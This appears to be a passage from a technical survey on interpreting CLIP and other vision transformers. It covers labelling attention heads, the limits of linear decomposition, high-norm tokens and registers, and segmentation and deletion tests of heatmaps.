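To check the result, Balasubramanian and colleagues used a DeiT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Its final linear layer has a weight vector for each of the 1,000 classes, and those vectors lie in the model's own space. The researchers ran TextSpan on them to give each component a reference list of ten class names without using CLIP. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan on CLIP's text vectors for the same classes, and counted the names that appeared in both lists.

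| Method | Share of names that match |
|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 |
| One map per component, no penalty | 0.155 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 |

Even with CompAlign, fewer than two names in ten match the reference list. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would match at a rate of 0.01, so the maps carry over some information. Exact matching also does not count near misses. One component's reference list consisted of indoor things such as a medicine cabinet, a desk and a library. CompAlign's list for it shared three of the names and included a filing cabinet and a bookstore, which are close to the reference. But it also included a snorkel, a red wolf and a mushroom.

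Giving each component its own map accounted for most of the improvement over the single map, and the orthogonality penalty added only 0.03. A CompAlign label for an individual component is best treated as rough, especially because the reference lists come from TextSpan and share its weaknesses.

### Scoring components against features

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a feature such as location or pattern often involves many components, and that one component can encode several features. They therefore score every pair of component and feature instead of assigning each component a role.

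The user first describes a feature through a few examples. For "pattern" these are spotted, striped, polka dot, plain and checkered. CLIP's text encoder turns the examples into vectors, and the method makes these orthogonal to one another, which gives $b_1, \dots, b_k$. The score of component $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big(\langle f_i(c_i), b_j\rangle,\ \Big\langle \sum_n f_n(c_n), b_j\Big\rangle\Big),$$

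with each correlation taken across a set of images. A component scores highly if its own output along the "pattern" directions rises and falls with the whole model's output along them.

To validate the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked the components a second way, by how closely each component's similarity to a text such as "striped pattern" followed the similarity of CLIP's own image vector to that text. Across five models, the rank correlation between the two rankings of components averaged between 0.68 and 0.85. For rankings of features within a component, it was lower, between 0.53 and 0.72. However, both rankings use the same mapped contributions and text vectors, so an error in the maps could affect both without reducing the agreement.

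The scores suggest that features are spread across many components, particularly in the models trained on ImageNet. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked DeiT's components by their scores for location and used them in groups of three to search for "forest" and "beach", a large fraction of the groups returned suitable images. In Swin and MaxViT, each component responded only weakly to any feature, but several together could encode one well.

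Another experiment suggests that the maps don't create the specialisation. The researchers used the scores to choose components that were strong on one feature and weak on the others, then searched for similar images using those components' unmapped outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components returned leopards and the fabric components returned other bags made of similar glossy material. However, the researchers tuned the number of components separately for each image, so these examples show that the method can work, but not how reliably.

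### Whether a head detects what its label names

A label such as "location head" can mean that text about places accounts for much of the variance in the head's output, which TextSpan measures. It can also mean that the head detects places, so its output depends on where a photograph was taken and not on something that tends to accompany the place. The output of a head that responded only to sand would vary along descriptions of deserts and beaches, so TextSpan could easily give the head a list that looks like locations.

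Gandelsman and colleagues checked their labels by retrieving the images on which a head's output was most similar to its chosen description. The images matched the text, and mostly matched for three randomly chosen heads too. But a head that responds to sand rather than deserts would also pass this test with the label "desert", because its highest-scoring images would still show deserts. Telling whether a head responds to sand or deserts requires images that vary one while holding the other fixed, or an intervention on the head.

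Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, first measured how coherent the lists are. They asked ChatGPT for a label summing up the first five TextSpan descriptions for each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models. Three other language models then judged whether each description fitted the label, and a description counted only if all three agreed. One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions by hand and agreed closely with the models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

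All five descriptions fitted the label for 32.8% of heads in a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, the highest share among the six models. The lowest was 16.7%, in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. These figures are inflated, because some labels are so broad that they would fit nearly any description in the pool. Of the eight fully consistent heads in the ViT-B/32, ChatGPT labelled one "Descriptive" and another "Descriptions".

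Madasu and colleagues then disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Disabling the fully consistent heads generally reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of random heads. In a ViT-B/16, disabling the location heads cut accuracy at recognising the country in a photograph from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This is evidence that the model needs the heads labelled "location" for that task, though it doesn't show which visual cue they use. The "objects" label was less predictive. Disabling object heads in a ViT-B/32 lowered object-recognition accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads.

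A head without a clear label can still contribute to accuracy. In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, disabling the 13 fully consistent heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 82.8% to 78.9%. Disabling the six least consistent heads lowered it further, to 75.4%.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) provide the most careful test of whether labels are specific, using models that generate text. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on that work, relates their algorithm to TextSpan. Their dictionary is the model's output matrix, which has one vector for each word or word fragment the model can produce. To find colour heads, they restrict the dictionary to colour words and rank all heads by the share of variance those words explain. They then reverse the sign of the top heads' outputs and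 compare the result with reversing random heads from the same layers.

In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, reversing 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words from its captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost the word "pink". Caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value on a standard measure. Heads that Basile and colleagues selected for recognising handwritten digits also mattered for traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

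They also tested a simpler way of choosing heads in a language model answering trivia questions, which was to rank them by the average score they gave to country names. Reversing those heads damaged answers about countries and all other answers equally, whereas reversing heads chosen by explained variance affected the country answers more than the others. So a head can write strongly in a concept's direction without being specific to that concept. These heads are in language models, not an image encoder, and reversing a head does more than remove it, because it pushes the output the opposite way and changes what later layers receive.

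## What the sum holds fixed

The contributions to an image vector add up exactly because linear decomposition holds fixed the attention weights, the scaling in the final normalisation, and the tokens that enter each late layer. The network computes all three from the image during the forward pass, so changing the image or one of the network's components would usually change them too. The sum therefore doesn't predict the output after such a change.

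### A token with no contribution can still matter

Suppose an attention head reads from two tokens, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. Token 1 has an attention score of 2 and a value of 0. Token 2 has a score of 0 and a value of 1. The softmax gives the weights

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{e^0}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.12,$$

so the head's output is 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The decomposition assigns all of this to token 2, and token 1 contributes nothing.

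If we set token 1's score to 0, each token gets a weight of 0.5 and the output rises to 0.50. If we mask token 1, so that the head can't attend to it, token 2 gets all the weight and the output is 1. The output rises in both cases because token 1 added nothing to the sum but took attention away from token 2.

The same calculation works for any head. If its output is $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, then masking token $i$ changes it to

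$$\frac{o - \alpha_i v_i}{1 - \alpha_i}.$$

The numerator is the decomposition's prediction, which is the old output minus the token's contribution. The denominator rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to one. For a token with an average share of attention in a ViT-L/14 (1/257), the denominator changes the result by only 0.4%. It matters for tokens that receive a large share, and vision transformers often have a few of those.

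A head's output $o$ changes with a token's score $s_i$ at the rate $\partial o / \partial s_i = \alpha_i (v_i - o)$, so more attention to a token moves the output towards that token's value $v_i$. A token can therefore influence the head through its score whenever its value differs from the current output, even if its contribution is zero.

### Removing a contribution can change nothing

The second example concerns layer normalisation. Two components write (2, −2) and (1, −1) to a residual stream that is only two numbers wide. The sum is (3, −3), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). (The learned scale and shift are left out here.)

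| Writes included | Scaling frozen at 3 | Scaling recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| First only | (0.67, −0.67) | (1, −1) |

If we keep the scaling fixed, the second write contributes (0.33, −0.33), a third of the output. But if we remove that write and normalise again, the standard deviation falls to 2 and the output is still (1, −1).

A vector of two numbers exaggerates the problem because subtracting the mean during normalisation leaves only one line of possible directions. In a real residual stream with 768 or more numbers, removing a write usually changes the direction of the sum as well as its length. The frozen calculation gives the correct new direction and omits only a common factor, the old standard deviation divided by the new one.

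This often matters little for classification. Multiplying every class score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, and CLIP's cosine similarity already divides by the length of the image vector. The accuracy figures from mean-ablation are therefore fairly safe from this problem. Claims about size, such as that one head supplied a third of the zebra score, are less safe.

The learned shift in the final normalisation is an exception, because the common factor doesn't multiply it. Suppose the scaled part of the output gives 0.60 for "zebra" and 0.50 for "horse", and the shift adds 0.15 to "horse" only. The model predicts "horse", by 0.65 to 0.60. If removing a component that contributed nothing to either class halves the standard deviation, the scaled part doubles and "zebra" wins by 1.20 to 1.15. The bias in an ImageNet classifier's last layer can have the same effect. Removing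 a single head shouldn't change the standard deviation nearly this much, but removing many components at once might.

### A late token is not its image patch

Balasubramanian and colleagues pointed out that the index $i$ in $c_{i,l,h}$ refers to a token at the input of layer $l$, not to a patch of the image. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), attention produces a weighted sum of local information only if each token is computed from one patch alone. In an ordinary ViT, this is true only before the first attention layer, so only there can a token stand for its patch.

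*SAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, makes the same point about classifiers that add up evidence from their final patch tokens. An influential output token may not be in the same location as the image region that supplied its evidence. The paper's model therefore includes a separate step that maps the evidence back to input patches, though this mapping is only approximate.

A contribution of 0.1 to the zebra score from position 57 in layer 22 describes only that position in that layer. Covering patch 57 in the photograph would not necessarily lower the score by 0.1. There is some reason to expect a connection between the two, because each token starts out as its own patch and later layers only add to it. Segmentation tests, which compare heatmaps of token contributions with the outlines of objects, partly address how much of that connection survives.

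Evidence from another way of reading tokens suggests we shouldn't take the connection for granted. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) treated each late patch token as though it were the final class token. For a photograph of an elephant, they computed an "elephant" score for every patch token, then compared the average score on the elephant with the average in the background. They repeated this across a large dataset of images with marked objects.

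| Model | Images in which object tokens score higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

In CLIP the background nearly always scores higher than the object. The architecture can't fully explain this, since two ViT-B/16 classifiers trained with different optimisation methods fall at opposite ends of the table. Poor accuracy doesn't explain it either, because the inverted models classify images well. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a one-layer toy transformer can implement the best possible rule for a simple task with infinitely many different sets of weights. Some of these sets give the object tokens higher scores, and others give the background tokens higher scores.

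These results show that a token's position is an unreliable guide to what one can read from it. They don't imply that CLIP's token contributions point to the background, because Schaffer and colleagues decoded the token itself, whereas the decomposition multiplies the token by a head's value-output matrix and attention weight before comparing it with a text. A high average score for the background also doesn't prove that information about the elephant moved there, because training may instead have pushed the elephant's own tokens away from the "elephant" direction.

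### High-norm tokens and registers

In some models, a few tokens keep little information about their own patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the output patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times larger than the rest. These tokens emerge around layer 15 of 40, mostly in background areas where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

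To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of its patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
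| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch than other tokens do, and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful information and reuse their tokens as storage. If a late head then reads from such a token, a decomposition by token will assign the resulting contribution to a patch of empty sky or wall.

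To fix this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and classification accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

The replication *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's "Base" model too, which is the kind of model that most CLIP decompositions use. A linear classifier reached 69.5% on ImageNet from one of these tokens, compared with 59.2% from an ordinary patch token, but the high-norm tokens were much worse for reconstructing pixels. Predictions of position from high-norm tokens were exactly right slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%), but they were further from the true position on average.

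Baxevanakis and colleagues also found tokens in DINOv2-L that receive a lot of attention without having a high norm. A search for tokens like token 1 in the first example therefore needs to check attention weights as well as norms.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced how high-norm tokens arise in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The tokens appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at those positions. The researchers picked ten such neurons from the layers up to that point, copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch, and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch.

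They also moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, so the high norms don't have to be on any particular patch. But when they set the neurons to zero without moving the high norms elsewhere, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model needs a high-norm token somewhere, or a bias in the attention calculation that has the same effect.

The first worked example may explain part of this. Jiang and colleagues mention a suggestion by Darcet and colleagues that OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens lie in the null space of the value projection, so the value matrix maps them to nearly zero. They would then resemble token 1, with a large attention weight, hardly any contribution, and a large effect on the output when they disappear. The suggestion is tentative, because it was meant to explain why registers hardly improve object discovery in OpenCLIP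 and wasn't based on measurements of token contributions. It is also hard to reconcile with the storage hypothesis, because a head can't copy information from a token whose value is nearly zero. A linear classifier can show that a token contains information about the whole image, but not that later heads use it.

In models with registers, a decomposition can measure how much of the output comes from patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, took DINOv2 models trained with registers and split the last attention layer's output at the class token into a patch part and a register part. They then tested how well each part reproduced the similarities between images given by the full attention output. In the two smaller models, the patch part reproduced them almost perfectly. In the giant model, which has 1.1 billion parameters,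 the register part did better than the patch part. For one image, the patch part had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full attention output, although the attention map over the patches looked clean.

The vector a register adds can vary between images, so mean-ablation can change the register's contribution. The giant model's highest-norm register has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but Lappe and Giese found that a few enormous entries dominate this comparison. Layer normalisation scales those entries down before the token enters the attention block, and the rest of the vector can carry information about the image. A heatmap that shows only the patches omits the registers' contribution, so a decomposition of a model with registers should report their share alongside the heatmap.

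### Ablating a contribution changes one edge

When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablate a component, they replace its term $c$ in the final sum with the average $\bar c$, which gives

$$M(I) - c + \bar c.$$

In circuit terms, this intervenes on a single edge, from the component to the output, and only that edge carries the average. If the scaling stays frozen, subtraction is enough. Otherwise, one has to normalise the new sum.

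Linear decomposition and circuit analysis are the same experiment on these edges. Replacing $c$ with the term from a corrupted image instead of an average would be activation patching of that edge. A direct contribution therefore supports a causal claim, but only about this narrow intervention.

A ViT-L/14 has 409 edges that lead to the output: 384 from attention heads, 24 from MLPs and one from the input embedding. If we count each head's query, key and value inputs as one connection, the whole network has about 81,000 edges. The decomposition covers about 0.5% of them.

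Those 409 edges are unusually easy to study. With the scaling frozen, the effect of ablating several of them is the sum of their separate effects. This isn't true for edges into a later attention block or MLP, where a softmax or another non-linear function acts on the combined inputs. The replacement also can't push later layers into an unrealistic state, because none of them receives it.

Measuring a total effect, by contrast, lets everything that the sum held fixed change.

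### How direct scores compare with interventions

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes the difference between the two measurements in a single equation. In this study of a language model, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) call the model's preference between two answers $y(x)$ and the direct score of head $i$ on that preference $s_i(x)$. When they set the outputs of a group of heads $H$ to zero and let the rest of the network respond, the new preference is

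$$y^{\mathrm{abl}(H)}(x) = y(x) - \sum_{i\in H} s_i(x) + \xi_H(x).$$

The last term, $\xi_H$, is the remainder that makes the equation true. It includes changes in the normalisation and the responses of later components. In the second worked example, if we take the first number of the output as the score, the second write has a direct contribution of 1/3, but removing it does not change the score. So $\xi_H$ is also 1/3.

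Li and colleagues prove that if the relevant average of $\xi_H$ is no larger than some bound, direct scores predict the effects of removing or replacing heads to within that bound. They point out that a small $\xi_H$ is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the residual stream being a sum. The relative error also grows when the effect is weak, because the same bound is then a larger share of it.

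Their experiments use direct scores only for an initial selection. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, prompts containing different numbers of the symbols B and C, and measured how the numbers changed its preference between two answer words. The procedure had three steps:

1. Rank all heads by how much their direct scores changed with the numbers, and keep the top 192.
2. Intervene on those heads one at a time, and keep 48.
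3. Build a set of at most 12 heads by testing combinations together.

Ablating the final sets removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. The first step could exclude a head that acts only through later heads, because its direct score might be close to zero.

Li and colleagues also chose the same number of heads by patching each one separately and ranking the results. They scored each set out of 2, based on how much of the effect ablation removed and how well patching reproduced it. With the symbols in random order, the sets built jointly scored 1.69, compared with 1.52 for those chosen by individual patching. Where a single head was enough, the two methods nearly tied, at 1.88 and 1.87. The joint search should have some advantage, because it optimized the same two measures. Still, the results suggest that interventions on single heads don't reliably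 predict the effect of intervening on several together.

There is less evidence of this kind for vision transformers. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, compared the two measurements in a large CLIP model with 48 layers, using eight ImageNet photographs. Their method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, turns a head's direct contribution into a picture:

1. Run the model on a photograph and on random noise.
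2. Start from the head's output on the noise, and move it towards its output on the photograph by 100 times the difference between them.
3. Keep the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at the values they had on the noise, so that only the direct path remains.
4. Give the resulting image vector to an image generator.

Takatsuki and colleagues then ablated heads, letting later layers respond, and measured how far CLIP's image vector moved. Ablating heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to move it further. But ablating some heads whose pictures closely resembled the photograph had little effect. The researchers attribute this to self-repair by later components.

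The factor of 100 may also be responsible. It makes even a faint output dominate the residual stream, and the final normalisation then discards most of the information about how large the output was. The picture therefore shows what a head writes but not how strongly, so a head that contributes very little could still produce a convincing picture.

Another of their experiments was more favourable to direct contributions. They placed an object, such as a flower, over each photograph and used a vision-language model to pick out the heads whose pictures showed the object. Ablating those heads one after another moved the image vector back towards that of the original photograph. This worked clearly better than ablating random heads from the same layers, and nearly as well as choosing heads by testing each ablation. So direct contributions can help researchers choose which heads to remove, even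 when they poorly predict how much removing any one head will change the output.

The register neurons show how large the disagreement can be in the other direction. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all 12 MLPs in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with their averages, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. It fell by about 20% when Jiang and colleagues zeroed ten of the same architecture's 36,864 MLP neurons and let the network respond. The experiments differ in the replacement (averages or zeros) as well as in the effect they measure (direct or total). But these neurons act mainly on patch tokens in the first half of the network, so a ranking by direct contribution would entirely miss what they do there.

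## Testing a decomposition by zero-shot segmentation

A token in a late layer can hold information from anywhere in the image, so a large contribution from the token at a zebra's position need not come from the zebra. To check whether contributions match the locations of objects, Gandelsman and colleagues turned the contributions into masks and compared them with human annotations. This is called zero-shot segmentation because CLIP was not trained on masks.

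### From contributions to a mask

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through CLIP once, and sum the contributions over layers and heads to get one vector $c^i_{\mathrm{token}}$ for each patch token.
2. Take the dot product of each vector with the text vector $T_c$ for "An image of a {class}", using the correct class.
3. Subtract the average heatmap over all the ImageNet classes.
4. Label every location above some threshold as object and the rest as background.
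5. Compare the result with the human mask, pixel by pixel.

Gandelsman and colleagues included step 3 to remove bias terms, but it also changes what the heatmap means. Because the dot product is linear, the value at token $i$ becomes

$$h_i = \langle c^i_{\mathrm{token}}, T_c\rangle - \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c'}\langle c^i_{\mathrm{token}}, T_{c'}\rangle = \langle c^i_{\mathrm{token}},\, T_c - \bar T\rangle,$$

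where $\bar T$ is the average text vector. The heatmap therefore shows how much a token favours "zebra" over an average ImageNet class. Suppose a token on the zebra adds 0.030 to the zebra score and 0.010 to the average class, while a token in the sky adds 0.025 and 0.026 (invented values). The raw zebra scores look similar, but after the subtraction the tokens get 0.020 and −0.001.

The input includes the correct class name, so the test doesn't depend on whether CLIP would have classified the image correctly. The masks are also coarse, because a ViT-B/16 has only 14 × 14 values for the whole image.

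### Scoring the mask

Studies usually report three measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that both masks assign to a region, divided by the number that at least one mask assigns to it. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over object and background, the two classes in the definition from *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025). Mean average precision (mAP) normally uses the heatmap before thresholding and is high when object pixels have higher values than background pixels.

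Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 30 of them on the object. A mask marks 40 pixels as object, and 24 of these are correct. It therefore misses 6 object pixels and correctly leaves out 54 background pixels:

- Pixel accuracy is (24 + 54) / 100 = 78%.
- The object's IoU is 24 / 46 = 52%, and the background's is 54 / 76 = 71%, so the mIoU is about 62%.

An empty mask would have a pixel accuracy of 70% on this image, but its mIoU would be only 35%. mIoU is therefore the stricter measure when objects are small.

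### Scores from 2023 to 2025

Gandelsman and colleagues used ImageNet-segmentation, which has 4,276 annotated images from the ImageNet validation set. They compared token contributions with heatmaps from several older methods, including raw attention weights, the gradient-based Grad-CAM, and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that propagates relevance backwards through the network.

Two later studies repeated the test with new heatmaps. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, built their heatmaps from MLP neurons. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduced CHILI, which reweights the token contributions.

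| Year | Heatmap | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
| 2023 | Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| 2023 | Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| 2023 | Token contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| 2024 | Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| 2024 | Chefer and colleagues | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| 2024 | Token contributions | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
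| 2024 | Second-order neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| 2025 | Token contributions | 76.78 | 57.14 | 82.89 |
| 2025 | CHILI | 78.79 | 60.22 | 84.86 |

Token contributions beat the older methods on every measure in both the 2023 and 2024 comparisons. Scores from different years aren't comparable, though. The mIoU for raw attention was six points higher in 2024 than in 2023, probably because the two studies used different CLIP models. The 2025 study lists the same scores for the older methods as the 2023 study, so it probably copied them instead of running those methods again.

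The neuron heatmap uses second-order effects, which pass from a neuron through a later attention layer and then directly to the output. For each class, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose second-order effects aligned most closely with the class's text vector, ignoring the sign. They averaged these neurons' activations at each patch, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, and thresholded it at 0.5. The resulting mIoU was 0.9 points higher than with token contributions.

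CHILI first applies a median filter to each head's heatmap, which removes isolated spikes such as those from high-norm tokens. It then weights each head by how well its heatmap overlaps with human masks on a separate set of images. The mIoU rises by 3.1 points, but the comparison with methods that use no masks isn't quite fair, because CHILI uses them to choose its weights.

Separating one named object from its background is also an easy form of segmentation. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* instead uses PASCAL Context, where the method must assign regions to many classes. It reports better results than earlier methods for ResNet versions of CLIP, and finds that combining neurons with heads works better than using either alone. For comparison, SC-CLIP, a segmentation method using a ViT-B/16, has an mIoU of 40.1% on that dataset.

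### What a good mask score shows

A good score shows that contributions favouring the class come mostly from tokens at the object's position. This wasn't guaranteed, because Schaffer and colleagues found that CLIP's patch tokens usually favour the background when read directly.

A simplified example, based on their toy transformer, shows how contributions can favour the object when the tokens themselves don't. Suppose a patch token stores evidence $u$ for a class as $u/\alpha$, and the attention block multiplies it by $\alpha$ on its way to the class token. The patch token's contribution includes this multiplication, so the class token receives $u$ whatever the value of $\alpha$. Reading the patch token directly gives $u/\alpha$, which has the wrong sign if $\alpha$ is negative. Something similar may explain why contributions produce good masks in CLIP even though the patch tokens give inverted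 maps.

A good score doesn't show that the model relies on the object's pixels. If a model recognises water birds by the water behind them, an accurate heatmap of what drives its answer should highlight the water instead of the bird, so it would score poorly. A method that always outlined the bird would score well but hide the model's mistake. A separate segmentation network could beat every method in the table without using any information about CLIP.

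Raw attention gives the same heatmap whichever class we ask about, yet its mIoU in the 2024 comparison was slightly higher than that of Chefer and colleagues' method. A method can do fairly well on this test without using the class, because there is only one foreground region to find and highlighting whatever stands out in the image is often enough.

An accurate heatmap can also get a low mask score when the model uses only part of an object. Gandelsman and colleagues observed that token contributions tend to highlight distinctive parts, while the neuron heatmaps cover more of the object. If CLIP recognises an elephant mainly by its trunk, highlighting the whole elephant improves the mask but explains the answer less accurately. The neuron heatmap also shows where class-related neurons are active, but not how much each location contributed to the class score. It averages activations without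 multiplying them by the attention weights that carry them to the output, and it ignores signs, so it may include neurons that lower the score.

Some segmentation methods change the network's computation. Schaffer and colleagues describe several that realign CLIP's final attention block, on the assumption that its inverted patch maps are a flaw. The new masks may be useful for segmentation, but they come from a computation that didn't produce CLIP's original answer. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) reports that CLIPSurgery, another method for explaining CLIP, had higher pixel accuracy and mask IoU on a larger set of 12,419 images because it tends to give high values to all the pixels in the object region. A segmentation mask should include all those pixels, whether or not CLIP used them.

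The study that introduced CHILI provides some evidence that a score can produce good masks without reliably indicating whether a part is present. It used AUROC to measure how well the full CLIP score for a part, such as a bird's tail, separated images of the same class with and without that part. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the part scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The CLIP score's AUROC was 0.495 on ImageNet, 0.485 on bird photographs and 0.550 on photographs of monuments. Yet heatmaps of the same score located parts on ImageNet with an mAP of 87.65.

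CLIP seems to give a high score for "tail" to any photograph of a suitable bird, even if the tail isn't visible. But images without the part were more often close-ups, which may have raised their scores for other reasons. CHILI's reweighting raised the AUROC only to 0.596 on ImageNet and 0.533 on the bird photographs.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on certain pixels is to change them and see what happens to its answer. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard tests of this kind. Both start by ranking pixels or patches from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.

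The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, a few at a time from the highest-ranked down, and plots the class score. If the heatmap ranks the most important pixels highest, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap gives a large area. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area combines the two tests into one score.

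For example, suppose we divide an image into four equal regions and delete them in the order that each of two heatmaps recommends (the scores are invented):

| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| Score with heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.56 |

Heatmap A does better because the score drops by more than half after the first deletion. These tests don't need a human mask, so a heatmap that highlights the water behind a bird can do well if the model uses the water.

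Tests that delete or blur parts of an image produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a falling score may reflect the strange input as well as the missing evidence. These tests also use only the order of the heatmap's values, so squaring every value in a heatmap of positive numbers would leave the results unchanged. A good result therefore can't confirm a claim that one token supplied a third of the zebra score.

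### Inserting a patch's internal activations

Izadi and colleagues also introduced a heatmap that comes from interventions inside the network. Their method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), tests how strongly the network predicts a class when it has information from only a small area of the photograph:

1. Run the photograph and a plain white image through the network, and store the activations from both.
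2. Choose a patch, and take the 3 × 3 block of patch tokens around it.
3. In the first two-thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a ViT-L), give those tokens the activations from the photograph and all other patch tokens the activations from the white image.
4. Recompute the class token through the network. After layer 16, let the tokens in the block update as well, while the others keep their values from the white image.
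5. Record the score for the class as the value of the chosen patch, then repeat for every patch.

This would normally require a separate run for each patch. Izadi and colleagues avoid that by giving each patch its own copy of the class token and preventing the copies from attending to one another. The entire heatmap then takes one ordinary pass on the photograph, one pass with many class tokens, and one pass on the white image, whose results they can reuse.

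Experiments by Izadi and colleagues on a CLIP ViT-L/14 support some of these choices. Replacing the white image with black, noise or the average colour made little difference to the deletion and insertion results. Inserting a single token without its neighbours worked worst. Stopping at the middle layers worked better than stopping very early or patching nearly all the way to the output. They suggest that tokens on the same object first exchange information, then absorb more from the background in later layers.

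The paper compares CAAP with ten other methods on ImageNet. The table gives insertion minus deletion and the pointing game score, which is the percentage of images where the heatmap's highest point falls on the object. Libra IxG+ is a gradient-based method that corrects for distortions in the gradients.

| Method | CLIP-L/14: insertion − deletion | CLIP-L/14: pointing game | DeiT3-L/16: insertion − deletion | DeiT3-L/16: pointing game |
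|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 41.52 | 74.22 | 33.28 | 82.81 |
| Libra IxG+ | 30.97 | 36.72 | 35.77 | 39.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.46 | 56.25 | 30.37 | 70.31 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 22.15 | 40.62 | 29.12 | 34.38 |

CAAP's advantage on CLIP comes almost entirely from deletion, where its area is 34.35 versus 44.27 for Libra IxG+. On insertion, the two are nearly equal, at 75.88 for CAAP and 75.24 for Libra IxG+. CAAP also has the best combined score on the ViT-L/16 classifier and on DINOv2-L.

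A method can be good at finding the pixels that affect a model's answer but poor at finding the object. On DeiT3, Libra IxG+ had the best combined score, but its highest point fell on the object in only 39% of images. CAAP's did so in 83%, though its combined score was 2.5 points lower. On CLIP, Libra IxG+ had the second-best combined score of the eleven methods and one of the worst pointing scores. Judging by their error margins, the pointing results appear to come from only about 128 images, but the gaps between the two methods are far too large for the small sample to explain.

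CAAP measures something different from both deletion and decomposition. Suppose any one patch of stripes is enough for the network to recognise a zebra. CAAP can give every striped patch a high value, while deleting one patch might change nothing because the others remain. Decomposition divides the score among the patches according to what each token contributed in the original run. CAAP's values don't add up to the output, and they can include influence that travels through later layers.

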